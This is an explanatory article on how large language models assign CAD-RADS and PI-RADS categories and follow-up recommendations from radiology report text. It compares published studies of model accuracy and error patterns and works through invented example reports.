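# How well language models apply radiology guidelines to report text: CAD-RADS, PI-RADS, Bosniak and Fleischner

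## From a written report to a category and a recommendation

A radiologist describes a scan in a written report, and the doctor who ordered the scan usually works from that text. For many common findings, expert committees have published guidelines for turning the description into a category, such as a number for how badly the coronary arteries are narrowed, or a recommendation, such as when to scan a lung nodule again. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, can propose the category from the written description. Their measured accuracy depends on the guideline, the model, its instructions, and who decided the correct answers.

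### What a report contains

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests that a report start with details of the patient and the examination, followed by relevant clinical information, the body and an impression. The body covers how staff carried out the examination, what the radiologist saw, anything that limited the examination, an answer to the referring doctor's question, and a comparison with earlier scans. The impression gives a diagnosis where possible and advice on follow-up where appropriate.

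Of these parts, the findings and the impression matter most here. The findings section describes what the radiologist saw, before any conclusion. The impression is the conclusion, and it often includes the guideline category if the radiologist assigned one.

Reporting practice varies, including in whether radiologists mention normal findings. The scoping review *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* compared six sets of reporting guidelines from different countries. Most recommended a similar order, and all six discussed advice on further tests or treatment, but only three recommended reporting normal findings. If a report doesn't mention an artery, the artery may have looked normal, or the radiologist may have left it out for another reason. A program processing an archive can't call the radiologist to find out which, as a doctor reading a single report could.

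### Why guidelines use categories

A referring doctor who receives a report written only in prose has to work out how worrying the findings are. Matthew Davenport, who chaired the working group on Reporting and Data Systems (the family of guidelines whose names end in "RADS"), wrote about this in the American College of Radiology's *Reducing Variability in Imaging Reports* (2021). Before BI-RADS, the breast-imaging system that began the family, mammography reports were so inconsistent that referring doctors often struggled to tell what the radiologist meant or what to do next. A RADS converts the radiologist's words into a code on a scale that Davenport says "expresses risk and informs management". The scale is ordinal, which means the codes have an order but the steps between them need not be equal.

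The four guidelines of interest cover different organs, and one of them produces no category at all.

- CAD-RADS (Coronary Artery Disease Reporting and Data System) covers coronary CT angiography, a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. In *CAD-RADS™ 2.0* (2022), Cury, Leipsic and colleagues grade each patient by the worst narrowing, from 0 for no plaque or narrowing to 5 for at least one completely blocked artery, and add codes for the amount of plaque and for special circumstances.
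- PI-RADS (Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System) covers MRI of the prostate in patients with suspected cancer who have not yet had treatment. Radiologists use it to score suspicious areas from 1 to 5, according to how likely a clinically important cancer is.
- The Bosniak classification covers cystic masses of the kidney, which are largely fluid-filled and may be harmless or cancerous. Its classes run from I through II, IIF and III to IV as the risk of cancer rises, and the update *Bosniak Classification of Cystic Renal Masses, Version 2019* defined several previously vague terms and moved more masses into the lower-risk classes.
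- The Fleischner Society, an international society of chest-imaging specialists, publishes guidelines for lung nodules that turn up by chance on a CT scan done for another reason. They lead to a recommendation, such as a repeat CT in 6 to 12 months, and they do not cover lung cancer screening, which has its own system, Lung-RADS.

Many radiology reports don't include a category. In *RADS ALPHABET*, Cannella, Lanza and colleagues (2026) reviewed sixteen of the systems that define these categories and described their adoption as uneven, with lower use among young radiologists and those outside academic hospitals. They suspect that this is partly because the algorithms are complicated and constantly updated.

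### The task, and three that resemble it

The model receives the text of a findings section, sometimes with clinical details such as age or symptoms, but not the images or the radiologist's conclusion. It has to output the category, with any modifier, or the recommendation that the guideline assigns to a patient who fits that description.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification*, took 2,100 coronary CT reports from one Chinese hospital and deleted the patient identifiers, the clinical history and the diagnostic conclusion. A medical translator put the findings into English. Three models then had to choose one of seven CAD-RADS categories for each report, and radiologists graded the same English text to supply the reference answers. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support*,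 used 347 cases drawn from published case reports, where the diagnosis can appear anywhere in the text. They had a language model rewrite the cases without explicit diagnostic labels so that the text was less likely to reveal the answer. Lorusso, Ruscino and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of large language models...*, asked for a recommendation as well as a category for 196 cardiac CT reports.

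Applying a guideline to a written report is a different task from reading the images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts reports from X-rays and mammograms. Such a model can miss something in the image. A text-only model relies on what the radiologist saw, so it can score perfectly on the text even when the radiologist missed something and the diagnosis is wrong.

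When a report's impression already states a category, a model only has to find and copy it. Copying is useful, but a high score on this task is no evidence that the model can apply the guideline. Rong and colleagues recommend using the stated category when it is valid.

Quiz questions about a guideline, such as those in *Reasoning vs. conventional large language models for BI-RADS educational questions answering*, test knowledge in a simpler setting than a written report. A model might correctly answer that 70% narrowing counts as severe but still miscount the arteries with that much narrowing in a long paragraph.

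### Five steps, with an example

Getting from the text to the answer takes five steps:

1. Check that the guideline applies to this patient and this examination.
2. Extract the facts that the rule uses.
3. Notice which of those facts are missing.
4. Apply the rule.
5. State the category or recommendation in the permitted form.

Here is a short invented report to follow through them.

> Coronary CT angiography for chest pain. Left main artery: no plaque. Left anterior descending artery: mixed plaque in the proximal segment with 60% narrowing. Circumflex artery: no plaque. Right coronary artery: calcified plaque in the proximal segment with 30% narrowing; distal segment unreadable because of motion.

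CAD-RADS applies here because the scan is a coronary CT angiogram in a patient with chest pain. It would not apply to an ordinary chest CT that happened to show calcium in the coronary arteries, and a model should say so. Assigning a category to that scan would be wrong, however plausible the category.

Extraction gives a short list of facts: 60% in one artery, 30% in another, no plaque in the remaining two, and one segment unknown. This looks easy because the invented radiologist wrote percentages. Descriptive words are harder, and near-synonyms can cause serious errors. Zhou and Chen traced 11 errors on thyroid ultrasound cases to the phrases "ill-defined margins" and "irregular shape", which their system treated as "irregular margins". The guideline lists irregular margins as a separate feature, so the mistake put those cases on a higher-risk branch.

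Software has to treat the unreadable segment as unknown rather than normal, but systems handle missing information differently. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) built a system that sorts free-text reports into templates and fills any field without information with "not mentioned". In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a model screened head CT reports for five kinds of abnormality and could answer only "yes" or "no/not mentioned". Combining "no" with "not mentioned" is probably acceptable when the aim is to exclude patients with a reported stroke from a research sample, but in the invented report it would record an unreadable artery as clear.

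The worst narrowing is 60%, which falls in the 50% to 69% band, so the rule puts the patient in CAD-RADS 3. The unreadable segment adds the modifier N, giving CAD-RADS 3/N. A full CAD-RADS 2.0 label can also include a code for the amount of plaque, which this example omits. For category 3, the usual suggestion is to consider a further test of whether the narrowing restricts blood flow to the heart muscle. If the worst narrowing had been 30%, the unreadable segment would have mattered much more, because it could contain a serious narrowing and a reassuring category 2 would be unsafe.

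A published test may cover only some of this. Every report in Rong and colleagues' sample came from a coronary CT angiogram, so the models did not have to decide whether CAD-RADS applied. The researchers also excluded reports in which image artifacts or incomplete descriptions ruled out a category, which removed the most serious cases of missing information. They did not score modifiers, so a plain "CAD-RADS 3" for the invented report would have earned full marks.

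### Language models and how researchers instruct them

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. In *Large language models for structured reporting in radiology*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) describe the development from the statistical language models of the 1990s to the transformer, the design behind today's models, which can focus on the relevant parts of a text. Unlike earlier models, transformer models could take on new tasks with little or no extra training, so a hospital with no labelled reports and no programming team can try one. Rong and colleagues, for example, ran their whole test through ordinary chat websites.

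Such a model applies a guideline by generating text, unlike a rule engine, which follows fixed rules and always returns the same result for the same input. The model can write out the correct rule and then name the wrong category, and it may answer differently when someone submits the same report again. Rong and colleagues submitted each report only once per model, so their figures don't measure how consistent the answers were.

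A prompt is the text the user gives the model, including the instructions. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt adds a handful of sample reports with their correct categories. A guided prompt states the guideline's rules and the permitted form of the answer. The zero-shot prompt in the coronary CT study gave the model the role of a radiologist, introduced the text as the descriptive part of a coronary CT report, and listed the seven permitted categories without defining them. This matters for a category like CAD-RADS 4B, which depends on which arteries are narrowed as well as how badly. The model had to recall that rule from its training, though a guided prompt could have stated it.

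Many newer models also have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering. Early examples are ChatGPT-o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Working in steps ought to help with a rule that involves counting arteries, but the CAD-RADS comparison cannot show how much. Rong and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5 in reasoning modes and the older ChatGPT-4o without one, so any difference in performance could come from the reasoning mode, the newer model, or both.

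Exact-match accuracy is the share of reports for which the model's category is identical to the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1 matched on 1,734 of the 2,100 reports, or 82.57%, compared with 80.19% for ChatGPT-5 and 53.62% for ChatGPT-4o. The measure treats all errors equally, so answering 4A when the reference is 4B lowers the score as much as answering 0 when the reference is 5.

The age of such results matters. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the models gave their answers in October and November 2025. Much of the literature on language models in radiology is older still, and mostly small in scale. Al Zaabi, Alshibli and colleagues, in *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, found 67 studies from 2022 to 2024, of which 53 were single-centre proofs of concept. GPT-4 was the most common model across the 67 studies.

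### What automation is for, and what a wrong category can do

Language models are more useful for assigning CAD-RADS categories to existing reports than for speeding up new ones. At Rong and colleagues' hospital, radiologists did not routinely record the categories during the study period, and nobody is going to go back and grade years of reports by hand. For new reports, an experienced cardiovascular radiologist assigns a category quickly, and Rong and colleagues point out that checking a model's suggestion case by case could use up the time it saved.

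Language models can extract structured information from reports at the scale of a hospital archive. Puttkammer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B, an openly available model, on the 2,186,982 reports in a Munich hospital's archive and obtained structured output for 96.5% of them. At their rate of 1,258 reports an hour on a single graphics processor, processing the archive would take about ten weeks. Their system sorted report content into template fields but assigned no guideline categories, so the study didn't test whether the model could apply guidelines.

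If reports had categories, a registry could count patients by severity, and researchers could assemble a study group without reading every report. In the head CT study, a model screened 9,622 reports, the researchers kept 6,516 cases, and a doctor checked a random sample of 471 reports by hand. Spot checks like this are realistic for research, where nobody treats a patient based on one label.

PI-RADS scores are also used for quality control. In the American College of Radiology interview, Davenport described comparing radiologists by how often the areas they score 3, 4 or 5 turn out to be important cancers. Too high a share suggests that a radiologist is calling too few findings, while too low a share suggests that they are calling too many or don't clearly understand the rules. If a language model supplied the scores, its mistakes would affect this comparison and could be wrongly attributed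 to the radiologists.

When a model's output is used to track follow-up, it affects patient care more directly. A recommended repeat CT helps only if someone books it, and software can list overdue patients only if the recommendations are searchable. If the model gives the wrong interval or fails to extract a recommendation, the scan could go unscheduled.

The harm from a wrong category depends on the direction of the error. An upgrade, which places the patient in a more severe category than the reference answer, can lead to needless referrals and invasive tests. For a kidney mass, it can mean surgery on something benign. Cystic kidney cancer is already "almost certainly overdiagnosed and overtreated," according to *Bosniak Classification of Cystic Renal Masses, Version 2019*. A downgrade can delay care for serious disease. The radiologists in the CAD-RADS study placed 900 reports in the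 severe categories. ChatGPT-4o downgraded 127 of them to category 3 or lower, ChatGPT-5 downgraded 37 and DeepSeek-R1 downgraded 23.

Of the 127 patients whose category ChatGPT-4o downgraded, 65 had catheter angiography within three months. In this procedure, doctors inject dye directly into the arteries and film it by X-ray. The results supported the original severe category in 56 of the 65. Doctors chose which patients to send, so that proportion may not hold for the other 62. Rong and colleagues conclude that a model's category should not overwrite a radiologist's category or determine treatment by itself.

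## CAD-RADS: coronary narrowing, vessel counts and special cases

For most patients, the CAD-RADS category depends only on the percentage by which the worst narrowing reduces the width of a coronary artery. The main exceptions are narrowing in the left main artery, which can lead to a higher category than the same narrowing elsewhere, and severe narrowing in all three major arteries, which can lead to a higher category than severe narrowing in one or two. A model that finds the largest percentage in a report and looks up its band will give the right category for many patients, but it will put some of those with the most dangerous disease in too low a category.

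### From percentages to categories

The left main artery is a short trunk that splits into the left anterior descending artery and the circumflex artery. Those two and the right coronary artery are the three major vessels. Cury and colleagues define the categories as follows and suggest a next test for patients with stable chest pain.

| Category | Finding | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No plaque and no narrowing | None |
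| 1 | 1–24% narrowing, or plaque without narrowing | None |
| 2 | 25–49% narrowing | None |
| 3 | 50–69% narrowing | Consider a functional test |
| 4A | 70–99% narrowing in one or two major vessels | Consider catheter angiography or a functional test |
| 4B | At least 50% narrowing in the left main artery, or at least 70% in all three major vessels | Catheter angiography recommended |
| 5 | At least one total blockage | Consider catheter angiography, a functional test or a viability test |
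| N | An unreadable segment, and no narrowing of 50% or more elsewhere | Another test may be necessary |

A functional test checks whether a narrowing restricts blood flow, and a viability test checks whether the heart muscle beyond a blockage is still alive. The rules cover only vessels wider than 1.5 mm, and they are easiest to follow from the most severe category down:

1. If any artery has a total blockage, the category is 5.
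2. Otherwise, if the left main artery has at least 50% narrowing, or all three major vessels have at least 70%, the category is 4B.
3. Otherwise, if any vessel has 70–99% narrowing, the category is 4A.
4. Otherwise, if any vessel has 50–69% narrowing, the category is 3.
5. Otherwise, if any segment is unreadable, the category is N.
6. Otherwise, the worst narrowing decides between 0, 1 and 2.

Here is an invented report that a model could easily get wrong.

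> Left main artery: 55% narrowing. Left anterior descending artery: 40% narrowing. Circumflex artery: 30% narrowing. Right coronary artery: 20% narrowing.

The largest percentage, 55%, is for a narrowing in the left main artery, so step 2 applies and the correct category is 4B. The percentage alone would put it in category 3. The left main artery feeds two of the three major vessels, so a narrowing there threatens far more heart muscle than one further along. Choosing category 3 by mistake would change the advice. For category 3, a doctor might order a functional test, while for 4B Cury and colleagues recommend catheter angiography and possibly a procedure to restore blood flow.

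The vessel count can also matter more than the largest percentage. A patient with 72% narrowing in each of the three major vessels is in category 4B, while a patient with 95% narrowing in the right coronary artery and no other disease is in 4A. Multiple narrowings in the same artery count as one vessel, so a report of two severe narrowings in the left anterior descending artery and a third in the right coronary artery is also 4A. The model has to match each narrowing to its artery before counting, and the descriptions may be several sentences apart.

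The definition of category 5 is ambiguous. Cury and colleagues set it at 100% narrowing, a total blockage, but in the same table they describe it as "total coronary occlusion or sub-total occlusion". A sub-total occlusion is a nearly complete blockage, which would be 4A by percentage. If a radiologist writes "subtotal occlusion" without a percentage, both 4A and 5 are defensible.

The guideline also recommends more aggressive preventive treatment, such as cholesterol-lowering drugs, for patients with more plaque. A separate table for patients who arrive with acute chest pain recommends considering hospital admission for category 3 and admission for categories 4 and 5. The findings section may not state whether the patient's chest pain was acute, so a model can assign the correct category and still lack the information for a recommendation. Cury and colleagues base the advice partly on expert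 consensus, because there are too few trials of what to do after the scan, and they don't intend the advice to replace clinical judgment.

### Bypasses, plaque and modifiers

Bypass grafts are difficult because they require a model to ignore part of the report. A graft is a vessel that surgeons attach to carry blood around a narrowing. If the graft is fully open, the narrowing it bypasses no longer counts. Cury and colleagues give the example of a patient with a blocked left anterior descending artery, a working graft to that artery, and mild narrowing in the other two major vessels. The blockage alone would suggest category 5, but the correct category is 2. If the graft itself is blocked, the category is 5. A narrowing inside a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, counts like any other.

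After the category, radiologists add a code for the total amount of plaque, from P1 for mild to P4 for extensive. They can use a calcium score (a measure of the calcified plaque on the scan), count the artery segments that contain plaque, or estimate the amount by eye. P1 corresponds to a calcium score of 1 to 100 or plaque in one or two segments, and P4 to a score over 1,000 or plaque in at least eight segments.

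Celeng and Takx (2024) point out in *Moving towards a uniform diagnosis of coronary artery disease on coronary CTA* that the same patient can have different plaque codes under different methods. If a report gives a calcium score of 80 and describes plaque in six segments, the score suggests P1 but the segment count suggests P3. Cury and colleagues tell radiologists in their main text to use the most severe result, but in a note to their table of methods they favour the calcium score or a measurement of total plaque. A model that follows one instruction could lose marks if graded by the other.

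The modifiers come last, in this order:

- N: an unreadable segment, when the patient is already in category 3 or higher.
- HRP: high-risk plaque, which requires at least two of four features, such as spotty calcium deposits.
- I: the result of a CT-based test of blood flow, which can be positive, negative or borderline.
- S: a stent.
- G: a bypass graft.
- E: a narrowing with a cause other than plaque, such as a tear in the artery wall.

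The code 3/P3/HRP/S therefore describes a patient with moderate narrowing, a severe amount of plaque, at least one high-risk plaque and a stent.

### Three models on 2,100 reports

Rong and colleagues used 300 reports from each of the seven main categories from 0 to 5. Two radiologists, each with ten years' experience of these scans, graded the translated text independently and agreed on 2,088 of the 2,100 reports (99.4%). A third radiologist decided the other 12. Compared with these reference answers, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about one report in six, ChatGPT-5 on one in five and ChatGPT-4o on nearly half.

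The human readers' agreement suggests that the reports contained enough information for someone who knew the CAD-RADS rules to classify them. Agreement was probably higher than it would be on unselected reports, because the researchers had excluded reports that were too incomplete to classify. The prompt didn't define the categories, so the models had to rely on their training for the rules.

ChatGPT-4o had trouble with both mild and severe disease. It graded only 18.0% of category 1 reports correctly and placed 77.7%, about 233 reports, in category 2. These made up more than half of all the reports it graded too high. They would do little practical harm, since neither category calls for further testing. Its errors on severe disease matter more. Judging from the published counts, it correctly graded only about 330 of the 900 reports in categories 4A, 4B and 5, a little over a third.

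ChatGPT-5's errors were much more concentrated, with 318 of the 416 on category 4B and category 5 reports. It was correct on 42.0% of category 4B reports, 52.0% of category 5 reports and 93.5% of the other 1,500 reports. Its most common errors were lowering 4B to 4A and putting total blockages in 4A or 4B.

Rong and colleagues think the models had trouble combining the rule's left main exception, its vessel count, and its distinction between severe narrowing and total blockage. This explains the 4B errors well. The category 5 errors are more surprising, because a single blocked artery is enough for that category. They may have occurred because a patient with one blocked artery and severe narrowing in the others seems to fit both 4B and 5, and the prompt included no explanation of which takes priority.

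DeepSeek-R1 made a different mistake more often, placing 14.7% of category 3 reports in 4A. The table shows how many of the 2,100 reports each model placed in too high or too low a category.

| Error | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any upgrade | 447 | 95 | 158 |
| From 1 or 2 up to 3 | 112 | 18 | 30 |
| From 3 up to 4A, 4B or 5 | 13 | 4 | 45 |
| Any downgrade | 527 | 321 | 208 |
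| From 3 down to 1 or 2 | 28 | 0 | 5 |
| From 4A, 4B or 5 down to 3 or lower | 127 | 37 | 23 |

The last row represents 14.1%, 4.1% and 2.6% of the 900 high-risk reports.

DeepSeek-R1's lead over ChatGPT-5 in exact-match accuracy was statistically significant, but that measure counts all errors equally. Rong and colleagues also sorted the categories into four groups by their consequences for treatment: 0, 1–2, 3, and 4A–5. ChatGPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 at choosing the right group. Their counts add up to 59 reports in the wrong group for ChatGPT-5, 106 for DeepSeek-R1 and 289 for ChatGPT-4o. However, this grouping doesn't count ChatGPT-5's most common error, confusing 4B with 4A, even though only 4B carries a firm recommendation for catheter angiography.

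The category-balanced sample also affects the overall scores. Categories 4B and 5 made up two-sevenths of the sample but are much rarer in ordinary practice. In the sample of Lorusso and colleagues, they accounted for 12 of 196 reports. ChatGPT-5 would probably score higher on an ordinary mix of patients, but it would be no more reliable for patients in those two categories.

The results can't show which company's model is best, because model and reasoning mode changed together. Translation into English may also have favoured the ChatGPT models or removed an advantage that DeepSeek-R1 would have had in Chinese.

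### What the angiography check can establish

Catheter angiography supported the radiologists' severe category in 56 of the 65 cases that ChatGPT-4o downgraded. The proportions were similar for ChatGPT-5 (11 of 13 patients) and DeepSeek-R1 (6 of 7), but both samples are very small.

The main problem is selection. Doctors tend to send patients for catheter angiography when their symptoms, other tests or the CT report make serious disease likely, so the patients in this check may well have been sicker than the other patients whose reports the models downgraded.

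Rong and colleagues also reported angiography results only for patients whose category the models lowered, so their results don't show how well the models' categories predict what doctors find inside the arteries. In nine of ChatGPT-4o's 65 cases, angiography supported the lower grade. The model had not necessarily caught a radiologist's mistake, because it had only the radiologist's description, and radiologists who graded the same description chose a severe category.

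### Tests with simpler reports or fuller instructions

GPT-4o did far better in other studies. Silbergleit, Tóth and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Gemini*, tested four chatbots on 100 recent reports from one American centre. ChatGPT-4o scored 87.0%, compared with 82.6% for Google's Gemini Advanced, 61.1% for the standard Gemini and 50.5% for ChatGPT-3.5. The reference answer was the category in the original report, which the senior author confirmed. The percentages appear to leave out reports for which a model gave no category. This would raise the score of the standard Gemini, which gave no valid category for 12 of the 100 reports.

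This task was easier because the reports followed a template that graded the narrowing in each artery, and the reference category was the worst grade. The researchers also merged 4A and 4B into one category 4. Under their rule, the invented patient with 55% narrowing in the left main artery would be in category 3, so a model that correctly applied the exception would have been marked wrong. Rong and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the studies to more detailed prompts in the earlier work, but Silbergleit and colleagues asked a single question with no rules or examples. The templated reports and simpler categories seem a better explanation for this result.

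In *Performance of large language models for CAD-RADS 2.0 classification*, Arnold, Russe and colleagues (2025) set a harder task by asking for the full code, including plaque and modifiers, and gave the models more help by putting the rules in the prompt. They created 200 synthetic German reports by recombining and altering text from real ones. Two radiologists agreed on the reference answers.

Llama 3 70B is an openly available model from Meta that a hospital can run on its own computers. It and GPT-4o each assigned the correct category to 198 reports (99%). GPT-4o got the full code right for 186 reports (93%) and Llama 3 70B for 185 (92.5%). The older GPT-3.5 assigned the correct category to 194 reports but the correct full code to only 32. Testing the category alone would have shown almost no difference between the three models.

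Scores may be lower on ordinary reports. One of the two radiologists who set the reference answers had also revised the synthetic reports, so the descriptions probably fitted the rules unusually well. Arnold and colleagues give two slightly different tallies of the reference categories, and GPT-4o's 198 correct answers are possible under only one of them.

However, they marked the full code strictly, giving credit only if every part was present and in the right order. Cury and colleagues themselves print one patient's code as both 3/P3/HRP/S and 3/P3/S/HRP.

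More recent models also do well when they can consult guideline text. In *Retrieval-augmented generation-enhanced large language models for comprehensive CAD-RADS 2.0 categorization*, a version of ChatGPT-5 that could retrieve such text assigned the correct category to 95.9% of 320 structured reports.

Lorusso and colleagues used 196 real reports from a hospital in Bari, Italy, and ran the models in February 2025. They asked the models for a brief conclusion that followed CAD-RADS 2.0, without giving them the rules. A senior radiologist wrote the reference answers from the report text, and a junior colleague agreed on 90.3% of the categories. Agreement was well below the 99.4% in the Chinese study, even though the Italian reports followed a standard template.

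Lorusso and colleagues report accuracies of 91.8% for DeepSeek-V3, 91.4% for GPT-4o, 91.3% for Microsoft's Copilot and 88.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These can't be exact-match accuracies. The senior radiologist placed 38 reports in category 1, for example, but DeepSeek-V3 placed only 24 there, so they disagreed on at least 14 reports. The totals for all categories show that DeepSeek-V3 could have matched the radiologist on at most 173 of the 196 reports, or 88.3%.

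The researchers probably calculated accuracy for each category separately and then averaged the results. This gives higher figures than exact-match accuracy, because a category 1 report that a model labels category 2 counts as an error for those two categories but as correct for all the others. If so, DeepSeek-V3's exact-match accuracy was probably around 70% to 75%.

Tarkowski, Muscogiuri and colleagues also used synthetic reports in *Application of LLMs in CAD-RADS Classification and Patient Management* (2026), which compared four models with a human reference standard. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so it isn't the percentage of correct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reached 0.997, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.962 or 0.990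 depending on the prompt. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse, and their results varied more with the prompt.

### Which errors recur

The severe categories were difficult to assign correctly in several studies. Tarkowski and colleagues found that 4A and 4B were the hardest to tell apart from other categories, and in some set-ups the agreement for models other than Claude was low or absent. In the Italian study, Gemini 2.0 Flash never assigned 4B, although the senior radiologist used it eight times. GPT-4o placed 28 reports in category 4 but specified A or B for only 14. The letter determines whether catheter angiography is an option or a recommendation.

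Models can get this boundary right when they are given the rule. Arnold and colleagues spelled out the left main exception and the vessel count, and GPT-4o assigned 14 reports to 4B, compared with 15 in the reference. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from recalling the rule rather than reading the report, though the tidy synthetic text would also have helped.

Models also often confuse category 1 with category 2, but how often they do so depends more on the reports. ChatGPT-3.5 placed only 5 of the American reports in category 1, while the radiologists placed 26 there. Gemini 2.0 Flash placed 20 of the Italian reports in category 1, compared with the radiologist's 38. GPT-4o made this error on more than three-quarters of the Chinese category 1 reports, but it placed 35 of the Italian reports in category 1, close to the radiologist's total. The Italian template tied each descriptive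 word to a percentage band. Without such a template, a model must have learned that CAD-RADS uses "minimal" for 1–24% and "mild" for 25–49%, although the two words mean almost the same thing in everyday English.

Models often leave out modifiers when the prompt doesn't explain them. Silbergleit and colleagues' sample included six patients with stents, and the two best models each added the S modifier in only two cases. None of the four models in the Italian study added an S or a G, although 12 reports mentioned stents and two mentioned grafts. They also missed high-risk plaque, which the senior radiologist had marked in 70 reports. A missing G is especially worrying because a model that overlooks a graft may also count the narrowing that the graft bypasses.

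When the prompt included the rules, GPT-4o found all six stents, all five grafts and all 23 cases of high-risk plaque in the German reports. It also wrongly added the high-risk plaque label to nine reports.

High-risk plaque is easier to identify from report text than from images. Celeng and Takx cite a study in which agreement between readers of the scans was only fair to moderate (kappa 0.40). The Italian radiologists agreed on every case because the reports already listed the relevant features. A model that scores high on this modifier can match a written description to the rule, but the original reader may still have misidentified the plaque.

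Category N, used for non-diagnostic scans, may be the most neglected problem. Tarkowski and colleagues found reduced agreement on these scans. In *Learning from Textual Radiology Reports*, Balaji, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a collection of 940 real reports from a Florida hospital, 19% of which were category N. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 were correct on only 42% to 54% of the category N reports. The Chinese and American samples contained no category N reports, so their accuracy figures don't cover this category.

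Some models have also invented categories. In the American study, ChatGPT-4o answered "CAD-RADS 6" once and the standard Gemini did so twice. In the Italian study, Gemini 2.0 Flash used a non-existent "4C" seven times. Software can easily catch these errors by rejecting any answer outside the permitted set, but this check would miss a wrong answer that is a real category, such as 4A for a 4B patient.

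Other errors seem specific to particular models. DeepSeek-R1 put 45 category 3 reports into the severe categories, compared with four for ChatGPT-5 on the same text and prompt. GPT-3.5 wrongly recorded a stent for 23 German reports, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did so for none. Llama 3 70B missed all five bypass grafts in those reports, although it did almost as well as GPT-4o overall.

The same change to a prompt can also raise one model's agreement and lower another's. Tarkowski and colleagues asked each model to answer once as a radiologist and once as a cardiologist. ChatGPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.896 as a radiologist to 0.715 as a cardiologist, while DeepSeek's rose from 0.637 to 0.768. Claude's stayed at 0.997. The CAD-RADS category doesn't depend on who assigns it, so the role shouldn't matter.

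### From the category to the next test

Models are worse at recommending the next step than at assigning the category. In the Italian study, GPT-4o recommended the appropriate follow-up in 71.9% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 68.4%, Copilot in 60.7% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 48.0%. All four did best on category 0, with 73% to 93% correct, compared with 19% to 48% on category 2. The category 2 rule is simply that these patients need no further test for narrowing, but the models' answers often differed from the reference on whether to order a functional test. For category 4 patients, the models sometimes underestimated the need for catheter angiography.

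Part of the gap may come from how Lorusso and colleagues defined a correct recommendation. They removed the clinical history, so the models couldn't tell whether a patient's chest pain was stable or acute. Their summary of the guideline is also firmer than the original in places. For category 5, it calls for urgent follow-up with evaluation for surgery or a procedure to open the artery, whereas Cury and colleagues list several tests to consider when the chest pain is stable. Only four patients were in category 5, so this difference can't have changed the overall score much.

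Tarkowski and colleagues also found that the models were much less accurate at giving management advice than at scoring. Their recommendations varied most for category 3, where the guideline only suggests considering a functional test and the decision depends on symptoms and existing treatment. The specialists also disagreed most about this category, so a model's answer could be marked wrong even though some of them would have given the same advice.

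## PI-RADS: prostate scores that depend on the zone

A PI-RADS category comes from three kinds of MRI image, and which kind counts most depends on where in the prostate the suspicious area (the lesion) lies. Two lesions with identical image scores can get different categories because one is a centimetre further in, in a different zone. Partly for this reason, Bose, Kumar and colleagues (2026) rated PI-RADS 9 out of 10 for complexity in *Multi-RADS Synthetic Radiology Report Dataset and Head-to-Head Benchmarking*. They gave a 5 to CAD-RADS, whose categories come mostly from one measurement, the percentage narrowing.

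### Two zones and three kinds of image

The peripheral zone is the outer part of the prostate, towards the back and sides, where most prostate cancers start. The transition zone surrounds the urethra and, in older men, is usually enlarged and full of benign nodules.

The three kinds of image, or sequences, show different things:

- T2-weighted images show anatomy. Cancer tends to look darker than its surroundings, and the radiologist judges its shape and edges.
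- Diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves through the tissue. Tightly packed cancer cells restrict the movement, so a tumour looks bright on one diffusion image and dark on a companion image called the ADC map.
- Contrast-enhanced images follow an injected dye. The result is positive if the lesion takes up dye no later than the normal tissue around it, and negative otherwise.

The radiologist scores the lesion from 1 to 5 on T2 and again on diffusion. The diffusion score is dominant in the peripheral zone, meaning it normally becomes the category, while the T2 score is dominant in the transition zone. Benign nodules in the transition zone can also restrict diffusion and take up dye early, so their shape and edges are a better guide.

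The other sequences matter only when the dominant score is 2 or 3. These are the rules in version 2.1, published in 2019:

| Zone | Dominant score | Other result | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | Diffusion 1, 2, 4 or 5 | Any | Same as diffusion score |
| Peripheral | Diffusion 3 | Contrast negative | 3 |
| Peripheral | Diffusion 3 | Contrast positive | 4 |
| Transition | T2 1, 4 or 5 | Any | Same as T2 score |
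| Transition | T2 2 | Diffusion 1–3 | 2 |
| Transition | T2 2 | Diffusion 4 or 5 | 3 |
| Transition | T2 3 | Diffusion 1–4 | 3 |
| Transition | T2 3 | Diffusion 5 | 4 |

The table omits size because the image scores already include it. A lesion that looks clearly suspicious on a sequence scores 4 if it is smaller than 15 mm, and 5 if it is 15 mm or larger or definitely extends beyond the prostate. For a lesion that looks less suspicious, size makes no difference. A 20 mm peripheral lesion with a diffusion score of 3 and positive contrast is in category 4, so a model that has learned to put every lesion of 15 mm or more in category 5 will get it wrong.

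Here is an invented report with two lesions.

> Lesion 1: left peripheral zone, 9 mm. T2 score 3, diffusion score 3, early contrast enhancement. Lesion 2: right transition zone, 12 mm. T2 score 3, diffusion score 3, early contrast enhancement.

The two lesions differ only in zone and slightly in size, and the size difference has no effect here. For lesion 1, the diffusion score of 3 is dominant, and the positive contrast result raises the category to 4. For lesion 2, the T2 score of 3 is dominant, and only a diffusion score of 5 could raise the category. The contrast result doesn't count in the transition zone, so lesion 2 stays in category 3. The patient's overall category is the higher of the two, 4.

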